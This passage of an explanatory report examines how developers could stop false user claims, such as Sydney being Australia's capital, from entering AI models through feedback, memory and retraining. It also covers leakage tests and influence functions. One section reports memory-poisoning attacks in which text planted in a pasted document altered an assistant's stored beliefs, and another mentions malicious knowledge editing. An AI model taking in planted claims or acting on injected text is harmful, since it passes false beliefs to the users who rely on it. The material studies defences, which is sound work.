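#### Agreement between users

Metales and Grabenheinrich suggest accepting an unsourced claim only after several independent people have made it. They borrow the idea from scholars of hadith, the reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did. These scholars give most weight to a report passed down through so many separate chains that the narrators could not plausibly have colluded on a falsehood. Copies of one report don't count as extra evidence. A new claim could wait in a temporary memory until enough people had independently confirmed it. The researchers did not test this proposal.

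The rule would help with news that many people witness, such as a road closure. But it would also let through common misconceptions, such as the belief that Sydney is Australia's capital, which people form independently by assuming that the country's best-known city is its capital.

Counting each user's objection as independent evidence could lead a model to a false belief. At Huang's main rates, a single objection should barely change the odds in a model that puts Canberra ahead of Sydney by 30 to 1. But if the model multiplied those odds by the same factor for each new objection, fewer than twenty objections would put Sydney ahead. If the objections all have the same cause, the twentieth adds almost no evidence to the first.

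### Keeping new facts outside the weights

A company can avoid some of these problems by storing new facts in documents or notes that the model looks up, rather than changing the model's weights. Metales and Grabenheinrich recommend this for facts that change often, need a traceable source or may have to be removed later. They think training is worth the risk mainly for stable facts that are used constantly.

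Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested whether agents can learn this way. Their company sells the memory system they tested. Agents handled each of 97 simulated banking requests four times and could search about 700 policy documents. In two of the three set-ups, the agent also wrote a note after each attempt for use in later ones.

| What the agent had | Mistral Large, requests solved | Claude Sonnet 5, requests solved |
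|---|---|---|
| Policy documents only | 6.4% | 24.8% |
| Also notes based on whether it had succeeded | 10.3% | Not tested |
| Also notes based on corrections after failures | 17.0% | 39.7% |

The notes were also useful to other models. Mistral Large solved 28.9% of the requests when it read the notes Claude had built up, and Claude solved 31.4% with Mistral's. This suggests a company could share what one agent learns without retraining. It also means a false note in a shared store could mislead every model that reads it, whereas one in a user's private memory affects only that user.

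The researchers used only correct feedback in this experiment and left wrong feedback out of its scope. As a precaution, an agent that knew only that it had failed could note what to avoid but was not allowed to guess the right action. A mistaken thumbs-down on "Canberra" could still lead the agent to write a note to avoid the correct answer.

Hossain and colleagues included false information in their memory tests, but it was about users' preferences rather than facts. They compared three ways to decide which statements an assistant should remember.

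| How the memory decides | Genuine changes followed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Favours recent statements | 85.7% | 51.6% |
| Judges by where a statement came from | 74.1% | 20.0% |
| Uses the history of the user's conversations (CAPTURE) | 83.5% | 11.5% |

An attacker who knew how CAPTURE worked raised its failure rate to 24.7%, which made judging by origin slightly safer. About half of the successful attacks in the main test used text that an attacker had planted in a document and the user had pasted into the chat. Checking that the user sent a statement therefore doesn't show that the user wrote it or that it is true.

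CAPTURE can also quarantine a doubtful statement so that it has no effect on replies. If nothing confirms the statement within about two weeks, the system deletes it. A developer cannot set a claim to expire like this once training has put it in a model's weights. When CAPTURE is very unsure, it asks the user a question. This works for preferences, on which the user is the authority, but a user who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will confirm it.

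### Comparing versions after training

Since some false claims will get through, a developer also needs to compare the new version with the old one. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, propose declaring before training which subjects an update should change. Afterwards, the developer gives both versions the same questions on other subjects and measures

leakage = share of questions outside the declared subjects on which the two versions choose different answers

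A company that wanted to teach its model recent football results would declare football as the topic it intends to change. If the model's answer about Australia's capital then changed from Canberra to Sydney, that would count as leakage. The company can run this test on ordinary questions from users because nobody has to know the right answers.

The researchers found a lot of leakage in models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. When they used a small set of added weights to update a model on one field or policy, only about 7–36% of the changed answers were on the declared subject. Accuracy scores hid much of this. After medical and legal updates to the two main models, 7–13% of answers outside the declared subject switched between right and wrong, but overall accuracy on those answers moved by at most 1.3 points.

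They reduced leakage by also training the new version to match the old one's answers on ordinary questions outside the declared subject. Many updates could then pass a test that allowed 5% leakage after a few hundred to a few thousand questions. But this training preserves the old version's errors as well as its knowledge, and one of two models lost part of a small improvement in medicine. A 5% limit could also miss serious damage to disputed facts. If a company tested 10,000 questions and only ten concerned common misconceptions, all ten answers could become false and the update could still pass.

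Usama and Qadir's method works on questions with a fixed set of answers but failed on open-ended chat, where the wording varies too much. Even with an unchanged model, processing the same prompts in different groups changed the substance of 11–21% of replies. To detect belief erosion, a developer could ask the model short, neutral questions about the facts users dispute and compare the probabilities of the answers as well as the top answers.

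#### Questions near the disputed claim

Metales and Grabenheinrich's damage test missed lies because it asked only about unrelated facts, and they suggest that questions closer to each claim might work better. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this. They trained models on false facts, such as Lyon being the capital of France, then tested them on other facts connected to the false ones through shared people, places or organisations. Answers that had been correct became wrong, even for facts five links away from the false one.

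Facts whose answers appear in many other facts were more likely to change, which is another reason not to assume that a model's belief about a famous place is safe. But in one 9-billion-parameter model, 93.9% of the correct answers one link away became wrong, as did 74.6% of those five links away. Such a small decline with distance suggests that the training may have harmed the model more generally. The researchers checked for this with only 50 unrelated questions.

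For the Sydney chats, nearby questions could include where Australia's parliament meets and which city has most of its foreign embassies. Some questions should also require the model to use the fact, since a model can answer a direct question correctly and still act on the false version. Tian and Rizoiu found a related problem in their bushfire study. They trained models on passages that gave the correct number of people, 24, but wrongly said that police had arrested them for arson. The models then reported arson arrests in 7 of 12 answers. Testing only the number would not have revealed the false claim about arson.

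The developer needs to keep the old version of the model in case the new one fails. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports that false facts inserted into a model's weights are hard to remove without the original model.

### Tracing a changed answer to its data

A changed answer doesn't show which chats caused it. *Influence functions* estimate this without retraining the model for every chat. In simplified form,

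influence of a chat on an answer ≈ g(answer)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × g(chat)

Each g is a gradient, a list of numbers that describes how the model's error on that text changes with each weight. H describes how the gradients change as the weights move. A large positive score means training on the chat probably made the answer more likely. A developer could calculate this score for the answer "Sydney" and look at the chats that score highest.

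In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) developed a way to approximate influence functions for reward models with less compute. They used it to detect common biases in people's ratings and to help raters judge more like experts. A company could use it to find the ratings that taught a reward model to prefer replies that say Sydney.

Tracing is probably easier for an attack than for a widespread mistake. If ten thousand chats each moved the answer slightly, none would stand out, so the developer would have to group the chats by claim and add up their effects. The scores are estimates, so the developer would still have to confirm the cause by retraining without the suspect chats.

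### What developers say they do

Meta's work on BlenderBot is the most detailed public account from a developer of how it filtered users' feedback. Shuster and colleagues wrote in 2022 that learning responsibly from the public would need methods that withstand hostile users. The team then published its results with troll filters and paid judgements. Its filters were for safety and general quality, not factual accuracy.

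Companies with current assistants say less. Google mentions human reviewers, Anthropic mentions data cleaning and OpenAI mentions sycophancy tests, but in these statements the companies don't say how many false claims from users get through, how many true corrections they discard, or whether they compare model versions on the facts that users dispute.

Outsiders can't easily find out which filters keep false claims out or what else those filters block. Lambert notes that preference data often combines paid work with ordinary consumer use. He adds that nobody outside the companies can measure whether a model's behaviour matches the instructions its annotators received, because the companies keep this work closed.
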